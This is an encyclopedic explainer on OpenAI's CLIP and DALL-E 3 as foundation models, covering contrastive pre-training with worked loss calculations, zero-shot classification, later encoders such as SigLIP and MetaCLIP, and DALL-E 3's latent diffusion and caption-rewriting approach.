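# CLIP and DALL-E 3 as foundation models, and how reliable they are

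## What are CLIP and DALL-E 3, and what is a foundation model?

CLIP and DALL-E 3 are artificial intelligence (AI) models from the American company OpenAI that connect images with written language. CLIP, from 2021, takes an image and a set of captions and rates how well each caption fits. DALL-E 3, from 2023, generates a new image from a written description. OpenAI published CLIP's code and trained weights, so anyone can still run it. DALL-E 3 is no longer available to developers. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* set May 12, 2026 as the date their access would end.

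Surveys class both CLIP and DALL-E 3 as foundation models. Stanford researchers introduced the term in 2021 for models that learn from broad data and then serve as the starting point for many other systems. A fault in a foundation model can reappear in systems built on it, so its reliability matters to people who may never have heard of it.

### One use of each system

OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, describes how to use it to separate photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. The user writes two captions, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and checks which one CLIP rates as the more likely match for each photograph. CLIP ranks the captions it is given and doesn't write its own, so it would still label a photograph of a rabbit as a dog or a cat. The user can make rabbits an option by adding the caption "a photo of a rabbit", without training CLIP further.

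DALL-E 3 generates images from text. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the paper by Betker, Goh and colleagues that presented the model, shows a picture it generated of a grinning ferret squeezing into a glass jar, with colourful candy around it and sunlight coming through a kitchen window. The prompt (the text that a user gives to a model) described all of this. DALL-E 3 is a diffusion model, which begins with random noise and removes the noise step by step until an image remains.

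OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which covers the system's risks and safeguards, describes a step called prompt rewriting. In ordinary use, a separate model, ChatGPT, turned a user's vague request into a more detailed prompt before DALL-E 3 received it. In one of Betker and colleagues' examples, the request "A bird scaring a scarecrow" becomes a short paragraph describing a sunlit field, a swooping bird and a scarecrow in tattered clothes.

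### How a computer compares a picture with a sentence

A photograph is a grid of coloured dots and a sentence is a string of letters, so a program cannot compare them directly. CLIP uses two encoders, one for images and one for text, to turn each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Each encoder is a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training. Both encoders produce embeddings of the same length, so a picture can be compared with a sentence, and training places embeddings of similar content close together.

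The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For an image embedding $z_i$ and a text embedding $z_t$ it is

$$C(z_i, z_t) = \frac{z_i \cdot z_t}{\lVert z_i \rVert \, \lVert z_t \rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it is 1 when the arrows point the same way.

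Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Say the photograph has the embedding (3, 4), the dog caption (4, 3) and the cat caption (4, −3). Each arrow has length 5. The dog caption scores (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 and the cat caption scores (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so the dog caption is the better match.

In practice, an image and caption that match well can score far below 1. Betker and colleagues used CLIP to grade image generators, and in one of their tests DALL-E 3's images had an average cosine similarity of 0.32 with their captions (the paper multiplies this by 100 and prints 32.0). A single score is therefore hard to interpret without a score for another caption or image to compare it with.

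### Pre-training, adaptation and zero-shot use

Older image-recognition models learned from images that people had labeled by hand. According to OpenAI, ImageNet, one of the largest such datasets, needed more than 25,000 workers to label 14 million images. Self-supervision avoids hand labeling by taking both the task and the answer from the data. For example, a language model may learn by predicting a word that the training program has hidden from a sentence, with the original sentence providing the answer.

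CLIP was trained to pick out, from 32,768 snippets of text, the one that had accompanied a given image on the internet. In this method, called contrastive pre-training, the two encoders learn to score true image-caption pairs higher than mismatched pairs. Calling it self-supervision is slightly loose, because people wrote the captions, though not to train a model. OpenAI called it "natural language supervision".

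Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large mass of data with no particular use in view. Adaptation comes afterwards and makes the pre-trained model do a particular task. Developers have several ways to do it, and the two OpenAI systems supply an example of each:

- Prompting changes only the input. The dog and cat captions adapt CLIP to sorting pets, and its internal numbers stay as they were.
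- A developer can train a small classifier (a model that assigns inputs to categories) on the pre-trained model's outputs. OpenAI built a filter for sexual images in DALL-E 3 by leaving CLIP's image encoder untouched and training a small extra model to predict a safety score from its embeddings.
- Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model's internal numbers. Betker and colleagues took a model that wrote image captions and continued its training on a small set of long, detailed descriptions, after which its captions became long and detailed too.

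A model works zero-shot when it does a task without training on labelled examples of that task. Sorting pets with two captions is a zero-shot use of CLIP. The term can mislead, because CLIP was very probably pre-trained on many captioned pictures of dogs. But it was not trained on photographs labelled for this sorting task.

### The Stanford definition

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) defines a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that developers can adapt to a wide range of later tasks. The report has more than a hundred authors, and its definition became the standard one in the field.

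The definition depends on how broad the training data are and how many uses the model can serve afterwards. It sets no minimum size and requires no particular internal design. It also doesn't restrict the model's inputs or outputs, so image models can qualify as well as text models. "Broad" and "wide" have no thresholds, which has caused a good deal of the later disagreement about particular models.

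In their introduction, Bommasani and colleagues give three examples of foundation models: BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018; GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator from 2020; and CLIP. Their abstract lists DALL-E instead of CLIP. That was the first DALL-E, from January 2021. The report came out two years before DALL-E 3, so whether DALL-E 3 meets the definition has to be argued separately.

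The authors also explained why they chose the word "foundation." They thought "language model" was too narrow, since the idea extends well beyond language. "General-purpose model" conveyed the many uses but hid the fact that the model is unfinished and needs adaptation before it does a specific job. They used "foundation" to mean something incomplete in itself that supports what others build on it. They also wanted the word to suggest structural safety, but conceded that nobody could yet tell whether these foundations deserved trust.

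### Emergence and homogenization

Bommasani and colleagues explain why foundation models matter through two ideas. The first is emergence, which means that a system's behaviour arises from training without anyone having explicitly designed it. They describe three stages. Machine learning, which spread through AI in the 1990s, let programs work out how to solve a task from examples, so programmers no longer wrote out the steps. After about 2010, deep learning meant that programmers also no longer had to specify which features of an image or sentence a program should use. With foundation models, whole abilities began to emerge from training. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, could perform a new task from a description in the prompt, although its developers had neither trained it specifically to do this nor expected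 that it would.

OpenAI reported that CLIP had similarly learned to read text inside pictures, which standard ImageNet models do not do. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and reading evidently helped.

Homogenization means that many systems are built on the same few models, and so share their strengths and faults. It grew over the same three periods. Machine learning gave different applications a common learning method, deep learning gave them a common network design, and foundation models gave them the same trained model. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that by 2021 almost all of the best language systems were adapted from a handful of models such as BERT. An improvement or a fault in one of these models could therefore spread across the whole field at once.

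The report's main warning follows from these two ideas. Developers do not know in advance what a model can do or where it will fail, because its abilities emerge. Since many applications share the same model, a failure no one has discovered may already affect many of them. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that models adapted from a foundation model inherit its defects.

The filter for sexual images shows how this can happen. The small model at the end of the filter receives only CLIP's embedding of an image. If CLIP gives a harmless image and a harmful one the same embedding, the small model must give them the same safety score, and training it further cannot separate them. Developers who fine-tune CLIP itself can do more, because they can change the embeddings. The abstract of the Stanford paper says that every adapted model inherits the defects, while a passage on bias says that AI systems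 "might" inherit them. The weaker wording is the safer starting point, because how much of a fault survives depends on the fault and on the method of adaptation.

### Three kinds of model with one name

Researchers call CLIP a vision-language model, and some use the same term for DALL-E 3 and for chatbots that accept photographs as input. These are three different kinds of system, and they make different kinds of mistakes.

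| Kind of model | Takes in | Gives back | Examples | What a mistake looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher | Images and texts | A score for each pair | CLIP, ALIGN | The wrong caption gets the highest score |
| Text-to-image model | A text description | An image | DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion | The picture omits or alters part of the description |
| Multimodal language model | Images and text | Text | LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL | The answer makes a false statement about the picture |

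A multimodal language model usually has three parts: an image encoder, an existing language model, and a small module that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process. LLaVA, an openly available model from 2023, uses CLIP's image encoder. This is an example of homogenization across two of the rows above, because it shows that a matcher can be part of a multimodal language model. A language-only model learns from, reads and writes only text.

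The term "vision-language model" is used inconsistently. Many authors reserve it for models that take images as input. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (2024) defines it as covering models with visual input and text output, and its examples range from CLIP to LLaVA, although CLIP fits the definition awkwardly because it returns scores. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) describes three families of models, none of which includes text-to-image models. One family is called "generative" because its models generate text.

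Others define vision-language models more broadly. In *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024) sort the field by training method and include models that generate images, though they warn that the groups overlap and that their main interest is in going from images to language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also lists making an image from a prompt as a use of vision-language models, and gives DALL-E 2 as the example.

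Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, avoid the difficulty by naming classes of models by their inputs and outputs. They classify DALL-E 3 as an image generative model and cite CLIP as an early design for the class that turns images and text into text. Under the common usage, DALL-E 3 is only loosely a vision-language model, and "text-to-image model" is more exact. The distinction matters because a finding that "vision-language models" cannot count objects in photographs, for example, is usually about matchers or multimodal language models, not DALL-E 3.

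### What reliability covers

Yang and colleagues define reliability as a model's capacity to do its intended job accurately, consistently and robustly, especially under distribution shift, when the data it is used on differs from the data it was trained on. Reliability here covers whether results are correct, whether they stay stable when the input changes, and whether the model inherits faults from its training data.

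Correctness is the simplest of these. It means that CLIP ranks captions correctly and that DALL-E 3 generates pictures that match their descriptions. When OpenAI released CLIP, it reported that the model was only slightly better than random guessing at counting the objects in an image.

A model is stable if changes that shouldn't matter don't affect its output. CLIP should give the same answer for two captions with the same meaning, but OpenAI found that CLIP's zero-shot results were sensitive to phrasing, and users sometimes had to try several wordings before the model performed well. An unstable model can still be accurate on a standard test, because the test may contain only one wording.

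Even a small pattern in the training data can cause faults. Betker and colleagues note that if every caption in the training set begins with a space, the resulting image generator will work badly on prompts that do not. Larger patterns can have more serious effects. OpenAI found that DALL-E 3 tended by default to depict people who appeared White, female and young, even when the prompt specified none of these traits.

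Yang and colleagues would place that last finding under responsibility, their heading for fairness, privacy, security and transparency. But unfairness is hard to separate from inaccuracy in an image generator. If it draws nearly every veterinarian as the same sort of person, it is unfair to other sorts of people and also misrepresents the profession.

Test results also depend on how much of a system the testers used. OpenAI released DALL-E 3 with prompt rewriting, lists of blocked words and automatic checks on prompts and images. Its outside testers used DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT and the programming interface for developers, and OpenAI cautioned that results could differ between the two because their safeguards differed. People who download CLIP get only the model and have to add any safeguards themselves.

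## How does CLIP learn from captions, and what can it do afterwards?

OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together, from scratch, on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the method and the first test results. OpenAI did not release the dataset, so groups that wanted to reproduce CLIP had to collect their own.

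### Collecting the captioned images

Existing captioned datasets were too small or too untidy. MS-COCO and Visual Genome, both labelled by hand, each had about 100,000 training photographs. YFCC100M had 100 million, but many of its "titles" were camera file names, such as 20160716_113957.JPG. OpenAI kept only the images with a title or description in ordinary English, which left about 15 million.

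OpenAI therefore drew up a list of 500,000 search queries and looked for image-text pairs whose text contained one of them. The list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. The researchers added two-word phrases whose words occur together unusually often, the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, and entries from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.

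Each query could contribute up to 20,000 pairs, which stopped common subjects from crowding out rare ones. Meta later turned OpenAI's brief description of this step into an exact procedure. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises it. The procedure keeps every pair that matches a rare query and takes a random sample of the pairs that match a common one. If 2 million captions contained the word "dog", each would have a 1% chance of selection through that word. The balance is only approximate. If each pair counts towards a single query, 400 million pairs average 800 per query, so CLIP was probably trained on far fewer than 20,000 examples of most subjects.

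### Why OpenAI stopped predicting captions word by word

At first, OpenAI trained an image encoder and a language model together to predict the caption of each image. This worked, but it learned slowly. Radford and colleagues compared three training tasks by how quickly a model learned to recognise the categories in ImageNet:

- In the original task, a language model with 63 million parameters predicted the words of the caption in order.
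- A simpler model predicted which words the caption contained and ignored their order (a "bag of words"). It learned about three times faster.
- The contrastive task kept the bag-of-words treatment of the text, but the model only had to identify which whole caption belonged with the image. This was about four times faster again, or roughly twelve times faster than the original task.

This is probably because online captions are hard to predict. A photograph of a dog on a beach might appear with "Max's first trip to the sea" or with "Cornwall, day 3". A model that has to predict the exact words spends much of its training on details that the picture does not reveal. A matching model only has to rate the true caption above the others, and the word "sea" may be enough for that. The final version of CLIP uses a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) as its text encoder,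 so it receives the words in order, but the matching task may do little to train it to use that order.

### One training step

OpenAI trained eight versions of CLIP with different image encoders. The best one used a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Its name, ViT-L/14@336px, means the encoder is large, uses patches 14 pixels wide and takes images 336 pixels wide.

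Each step of training went as follows:

1. The training program drew 32,768 image-text pairs from the dataset and cropped each image to a random square.
2. The image encoder turned each image into an embedding, and the text encoder did the same for each caption.
3. The program calculated the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. This gave a table with just over a billion entries, of which only the 32,768 on the diagonal belonged to true pairs.
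4. It calculated the loss, a single number that measures how badly the encoders had matched the batch.
5. It adjusted the internal numbers of both encoders slightly to reduce the loss.

OpenAI went through the whole dataset 32 times, which comes to about 390,000 steps.

For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right)$$

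The first fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the true caption when it compares image $i$ with all the captions. The second is the probability that it gives to the true image when it compares caption $i$ with all the images. The negative logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1, and it rises as the probability falls. Researchers call this loss a symmetric cross-entropy loss because it averages the errors from matching images to captions and captions to images. The temperature, $\tau$, controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probabilities.

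### A batch of three

The arithmetic is easier to follow with three pairs. The similarities below are invented, but they are in a realistic range:

| | "a dog" | "a cat" | "a rabbit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Cat photograph | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Rabbit photograph | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

OpenAI started the temperature at 0.07. Dividing the dog photograph's scores by 0.07 gives 4.29, 2.86 and 2.14. Raising $e$ to each of these powers gives 72.7, 17.4 and 8.5, which add up to 98.6. The true caption has a probability of 72.7 / 98.6, or about 0.74, and contributes −log 0.74, or about 0.31, to the loss. Giving all three captions equal probability would contribute 1.10.

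The second half of the formula uses the columns of the table. The caption "a dog" scores 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10 with the three photographs, which gives the correct photograph a probability of 0.81. The loss for the batch, averaged over all three rows and three columns, is about 0.30.

Training adjusts the temperature along with the encoders, and OpenAI capped the multiplier at 100 because training became unstable above that. At the cap, the dog photograph's scores become 30, 20 and 15. The true caption's probability rises to about 0.99995, and its contribution to the loss falls from 0.31 to about 0.00005, although the similarities have not changed.

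A high multiplier also increases the loss from mistakes. If the first two scores were swapped, so that the dog photograph scored 0.20 with "a dog" and 0.30 with "a cat", it would add about 1.7 to the loss at the starting temperature and about 10 at the cap. So with a high multiplier, pairs that CLIP already matches comfortably have almost no effect on training, and most of the adjustment comes from errors and near misses.

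Real batches need a high multiplier because they contain so many wrong captions. If the true caption scores 0.30 and the other 32,767 each score 0.10, the true caption's probability is only about 0.0005 at the starting multiplier, but about 0.9999 at the multiplier's cap.

The loss treats every caption in the batch except the image's own as wrong. This is sometimes a mistake, because a batch of 32,768 pairs may contain several photographs of dogs on beaches, and the caption of one may also fit another. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) describe the assumption as "noisy and imperfect" in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, though their own method also makes it.

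### Turning class names into a classifier

The last layer of a conventional image classifier has a list of weights for each class. The classifier multiplies the image's features by each list, adds up the products and chooses the class with the largest total. Developers train the weights on labelled photographs, and to add a class they have to collect more photographs and train again.

With CLIP, the text encoder supplies the classifier's weights. To sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories, a user writes a caption for each category, runs the captions through the text encoder once, and can store the resulting 1,000 embeddings. CLIP then compares each new photograph's embedding with the stored ones, multiplies the similarities by the learned scale and converts them to probabilities, as in training. It chooses the category with the highest probability. Radford and colleagues point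 out that each training batch was a task of this kind, with 32,768 classes and one example of each.

The probabilities compare the captions on the list with one another. They don't measure whether any of the captions is right.

**Example – A rabbit in the pet sorter**

Suppose the dog-and-cat sorter receives a photograph of a rabbit. The photograph has a low similarity with both captions, 0.20 for dog and 0.17 for cat, but with a multiplier of 100, CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 95%. A user who sees only the percentage could easily mistake it for a confident identification.

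### How the wording of the captions matters

A class name alone often makes a poor caption. ImageNet has separate categories for construction cranes and the birds, and the word "crane" doesn't distinguish them. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" is a breed of dog, but a text encoder without that context could just as easily encode it as an athlete. Single words were also rare among CLIP's training captions, which were usually full sentences.

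OpenAI found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points over the class name alone. More specific wording helped on other datasets. The researchers added "a type of pet" for breeds of cat and dog, wrote "a satellite photo of" for satellite images, and put quotation marks around text or numbers that CLIP had to read.

OpenAI gained a further 3.5 points of accuracy on ImageNet by combining 80 templates, including "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}". For each class, it averaged the 80 text embeddings into one, so classifying a photograph took no more computation than before. Together, better wording and averaging the embeddings raised accuracy by almost 5 points on average across 36 datasets, about the same gain as using four times more computation with plain class names.

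These gains take little effort, but a CLIP accuracy score therefore depends on the captions used in the test as well as on the model. Someone who downloads CLIP and types in bare class names should expect lower accuracy than OpenAI reported.

### How well the original CLIP performed

The best CLIP model correctly classified 76.2% of ImageNet test photographs without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. Visual N-Grams, the 2017 zero-shot method that OpenAI compared it with, had reached 11.5%. CLIP also matched the original ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network trained on all of the labelled examples. The correct category was among CLIP's top five answers for 95% of the photographs.

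The jump from 11.5% to 76.2% came from four years of progress in the field as well as the new method. Compared with Visual N-Grams, CLIP had ten times more training data and a vision model that needed nearly 100 times more computation per prediction, and it probably used over 1,000 times more computation for training. For a closer comparison, OpenAI trained a smaller CLIP on the Visual N-Grams dataset. It matched the older method's ImageNet score within a day on a single graphics processor, so CLIP's method was clearly more efficient. The full model's 76.2% was still well below the 88.4% scored by the best supervised model of the time.

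Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a supervised baseline on 27 datasets. For each dataset, they trained a simple classifier on the features of a ResNet-50, using the dataset's own labelled examples. CLIP scored higher on 16 datasets. It was more than 20 points ahead at recognising car models and dishes of food, and 14.5 points ahead on Kinetics700, a dataset of human actions in video. But it was more than 10 points behind on flower species and aircraft models, and it was weak at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in tissue samples and judging the distance to the nearest car.

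Beating ResNet-50 on 16 of 27 datasets is a good result for a model with no labelled examples, but ResNet-50 was a modest baseline by 2021. A harder test compares zero-shot CLIP with a supervised classifier that uses CLIP's own embeddings. On most datasets, the zero-shot version scored 10 to 25 points lower, so the embeddings contained information that it did not use when working from captions alone.

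Radford and colleagues also estimated how many labelled examples of each class a classifier on those embeddings would need to match the zero-shot result. The median was 5.4, and the range was from less than one to 184. As a rough rule for developers, classifying with captions is a quick way to start, but on many tasks a handful of labelled photographs per class will do better.

Classifiers trained on full sets of labelled examples did better with CLIP's embeddings than with those of any other model in the comparison. A classifier built on CLIP's embeddings beat one built on the best available ImageNet model on 21 of the 27 datasets. Training a classifier this way on ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy there from 76.2% to 85.4%, but did not improve its accuracy on photographs from other sources.

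### OpenCLIP and the importance of data

OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web. The survey *Foundational Models Defining a New Era in Vision* (2023) reports that OpenCLIP's performance changed with scale somewhat differently from that of OpenAI's models, and that researchers suggested the training data were the cause.

Later comparisons support that explanation. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) lists zero-shot ImageNet scores for several models that share CLIP's ViT-L/14 design and take images 224 pixels wide. OpenCLIP scored 74.0% and OpenAI's CLIP 75.5%. MetaCLIP, Meta's English-language reconstruction of CLIP's data selection, scored 79.2%, and DFN, which uses a trained network to choose its data, scored 82.2%. The DFN score needs some caution because its developers fine-tuned the selecting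 network on ImageNet and two other datasets that appear in the tests.

The public data also depend partly on OpenAI, because LAION's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to decide which image-caption pairs from the web to keep. Chuang and colleagues compare this to distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. If CLIP gave a correct caption a low score in 2021, that pair may be missing from the data other people used to train models years later.

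### SigLIP's simpler loss

In CLIP's loss, the probability for one pair depends on every other score in its row or column. Zhai and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, replaced this with a separate yes-or-no question for each pair: do this image and this text belong together? Their model is SigLIP, after the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Its loss is

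$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,s_{ij}+b)}}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other. The multiplier $t$ serves the same purpose as CLIP's temperature, and $b$ is an added constant. Training adjusts both, starting from $t = 10$ and $b = -10$. At these values, a pair with zero similarity gets a match probability of about 0.00005. This is a sensible starting point because only one combination in 32,768 is a true pair in a batch of that size. Without the constant, the many mismatches would dominate the first steps of training.

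The main benefit of the sigmoid loss is that it needs less memory. Because it treats each pair separately, the chips that share the work never need to hold the whole table of similarities at once. On four of Google's processors, Zhai and colleagues could fit a batch of 4,096 pairs with the sigmoid loss and 2,048 with CLIP's. The sigmoid loss also gave clearly better accuracy in batches smaller than about 16,000, but the difference shrank as batches grew. They tried batches of up to a million and found little benefit beyond about 32,000, close to the size OpenAI had chosen.

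The largest SigLIP models reached 83.2% on ImageNet. Since the two losses perform similarly in large batches, most of that improvement over CLIP probably came from other changes, including larger encoders and Google's private WebLI dataset. Like CLIP, SigLIP always picks one of the listed classes. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that users typically convert both models' scores into probabilities across those classes.

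### The leading encoders of 2025 and 2026

SigLIP 2, which Google DeepMind released in February 2025, combines the matching task with caption prediction, which OpenAI had abandoned. During training, a temporary module learns to write captions and locate the objects they mention. For the last fifth of training, Tschannen and colleagues added two tasks that use only images. In one, the encoder receives part of an image and must produce an embedding like that of the whole. In the other, it must predict the features of hidden patches. These tasks improve the embeddings of individual patches, which matter for outlining objects or estimating depth. The largest SigLIP 2 model scored 85.0% on ImageNet.

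The largest SigLIP 2 model is also much better than CLIP at finding the photograph that matches a caption. In one standard test, it ranked the right photograph first among thousands for 56.1% of captions, compared with 36.5% for CLIP's ViT-L/14.

In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead kept the contrastive loss for their main model and improved the rest of the training. They began with small images and enlarged them in stages, doubled the batch size in their early experiments, and varied the cropping and brightness more heavily. Most of these changes added half a percentage point or less to accuracy on ImageNet, but more to an average that included harder sets of photographs. The final model, trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs and then on 22 million videos with machine-written captions, scored 85.4% on ImageNet.

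The Meta team also found that contrastive training alone had produced good features for locating objects and answering questions about images. These features were in the network's middle layers, and the final embedding did not expose them. CLIP may therefore fail on a detail because it is missing from the encoder's output, even though an earlier layer captured it.

MetaCLIP 2 extends CLIP's training to captions in many languages. OpenAI built its query list from English sources, and most later versions of CLIP also discarded captions in other languages. Chuang and colleagues made separate concept lists for more than 300 languages, each with its own limit on common concepts. They also enlarged the batches so that the model trained on as many English pairs as before. With a sufficiently large encoder, the additional languages also improved results in English, raising ImageNet accuracy from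 80.5% to 81.3%. With the smaller ViT-L/14, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 78.8%.

The best model depends on the language. In Chuang and colleagues' comparison, a SigLIP 2 model beat MetaCLIP 2 on ImageNet in English by 83.2% to 81.3%. When the category names and prompts were in 280 other languages, MetaCLIP 2 won by 50.2% to 40.8%.

The table gives ImageNet scores from Radford, Tschannen, Chuang, Bolya and their colleagues. The models differ in size and image resolution, so the scores do not isolate the effect of each change.

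| Model | Parameters in image encoder | Image width (pixels) | Main change from CLIP | Zero-shot ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.3 billion | 336 | None | 76.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.3 billion | 224 | Public data | 74.0% |
| SigLIP So400m/14 | 0.4 billion | 384 | Yes-or-no loss for each pair | 83.2% |
| SigLIP 2 g/16 | 1.1 billion | 384 | Captioning and image-only tasks | 85.0% |
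| MetaCLIP 2 ViT-H/14 | 0.6 billion | 224 | Data in over 300 languages | 81.3% |
| Perception Encoder G | 1.9 billion | 448 | Revised training, then video | 85.4% |

The smaller Perception Encoder is a fairer comparison, because its image encoder is about the same size as CLIP's and also takes images 336 pixels wide. It scored 83.5%, about seven points more than CLIP, partly because it learned to copy the larger model's outputs.

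ImageNet no longer separates the leading models well. CoCa, a private Google model from 2022, had already reached 86.3% on it, although Bolya and colleagues suspect that its private training data suited the test. Work in 2026 has concentrated on other abilities. *TIPSv2* (2026) combines CLIP's loss with two image-only losses to match text to individual patches of an image as well as to the whole. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) extends SigLIP's recipe to video and sound, using one set of parameters for all of them.

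Many developers now use these encoders as components of multimodal language models. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks combinations of encoder and language model by their average score on a range of tests, and the top nine all use versions of SigLIP 2. But the 2021 CLIP model is still widely used. Most of the multimodal language models tested in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as their image encoder.

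In the same study, replacing it with a stronger DFN encoder worked better when the module connecting the encoder to the language model had its own round of pre-training. Scores on fine-grained classification then rose by 4.5 points. Without that round, they rose by 2.8 points, and accuracy on general questions about images fell by 2.5 points.

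## How was DALL-E 3 built, and what did it improve?

OpenAI designed DALL-E 3 to follow prompts more closely than earlier image generators, which often ignored words or confused their meaning. Betker and colleagues suspected that poor training captions were a large part of the problem. They trained a separate model to write better captions, which OpenAI used for almost all of DALL-E 3's training.

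### Three generations of DALL-E

The first DALL-E (2021) worked much like a language model. It treated an image as a sequence of tokens, which are small units from a fixed vocabulary, and predicted them one after another from the caption. DALL-E 2 (2022) was a diffusion model that relied on CLIP. One part predicted a CLIP image embedding from the caption, and another part generated an image from that embedding.

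DALL-E 3 also uses diffusion, but it processes the prompt with T5, a text encoder that Google trained on text alone. CLIP still helped produce the training captions.

Other researchers had already tried to make generators follow prompts better. One group encoded the prompts with a language model trained on large amounts of text. Another built a bigger generator and also trained it on some machine-written captions, so Betker and colleagues don't claim that idea as their own. They added a captioner that writes more descriptive captions and measured how much those captions help.

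### How latent diffusion produces an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training examples are easy to produce because a program can add random noise to any image and then check whether the model can identify that noise. A latent diffusion model does this on a compressed version of the image, called a latent.

An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses an image and one that restores it. In Betker and colleagues' caption experiments, the autoencoder reduced the height and width of each image by a factor of eight, so an image of 256 by 256 pixels became a grid of 32 by 32 positions, each holding a short list of numbers. The main network therefore had 1,024 positions to process instead of 65,536 pixels.

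Each step of training a latent diffusion model goes as follows:

1. The training program takes an image and its caption. The autoencoder compresses the image into a latent, $z_0$, and the text encoder turns the caption into a series of embeddings, $c$.
2. The program picks a noise level, $t$, at random and mixes the latent with random noise, $\varepsilon$.
3. The denoising network receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the caption, and predicts the noise.
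4. The program measures the error in the prediction and adjusts the network slightly to reduce it.

The usual formula for the mixing is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 at low noise levels, where the latent is almost intact, and close to 0 at high ones, where almost nothing of it remains. Betker and colleagues do not give the loss they used. The standard one for this kind of model is

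$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,c,\,\varepsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$ is the network's prediction of the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the real noise and the prediction, averaged over many images, captions, noise levels and random draws.

For example, if one number in the latent is 2, the noise is −1 and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, the noisy value is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1. If the network predicts −0.5 for the noise, the squared error is 0.25. Working backwards from that prediction gives an estimate of (1 + 0.3) / 0.8, or about 1.6, for the original value, whereas a perfect prediction would give 2.

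To generate a picture, the system starts with a latent of pure noise and uses the network's predictions to remove the noise step by step. The network receives the prompt at every step, so the prompt can influence both the overall layout, which tends to settle early, and the finer details. A decoder then turns the final latent into pixels.

A very noisy latent could be almost any picture, so during training the network can predict the noise better if the caption describes what the picture contains. If captions of kitchens never mention the sink, the network still learns that kitchens have sinks, but it gets few examples that link the word "sink" to the object.

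### Why captions from the web are poor training material

The people who write captions mostly name the main subject. Betker and colleagues list what they tend to leave out:

- objects in the background, such as a stop sign beside a pavement
- where objects are and how many there are
- ordinary details such as colour and size
- any words that appear in the picture.

Some captions are wrong or have little to do with the picture. Many come from alt text, the description that a web page attaches to an image for people who cannot see it, and website owners often fill it with advertising or jokes. Captions also leave out details such as the number of objects or which object has which colour, and image generators got much the same details wrong.

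### Training a model to write captions

The captioner is a language model that can also use an image. It learns to predict each token of a caption from the tokens before it and from CLIP's embedding of the picture. A photograph consists of many thousands of pixel values, which a language model cannot process efficiently, and the embedding is a compact substitute. In slightly simplified form, training raises the score

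$$S(w, x) = \sum_{j} \log P\big(w_j \mid w_{j-k}, \ldots, w_{j-1};\, F(x)\big)$$

where $w_j$ is token number $j$ of the caption, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens that the model uses, and $F(x)$ is the CLIP embedding of image $x$. The score rises when the model gives higher probabilities to the words of the real caption.

OpenAI had dropped word prediction when it trained CLIP, but for DALL-E 3 it needed a model that could write captions. Betker and colleagues trained the captioner both to predict words and to match images with text, as CLIP does, at once. Google had trained CoCa the same way.

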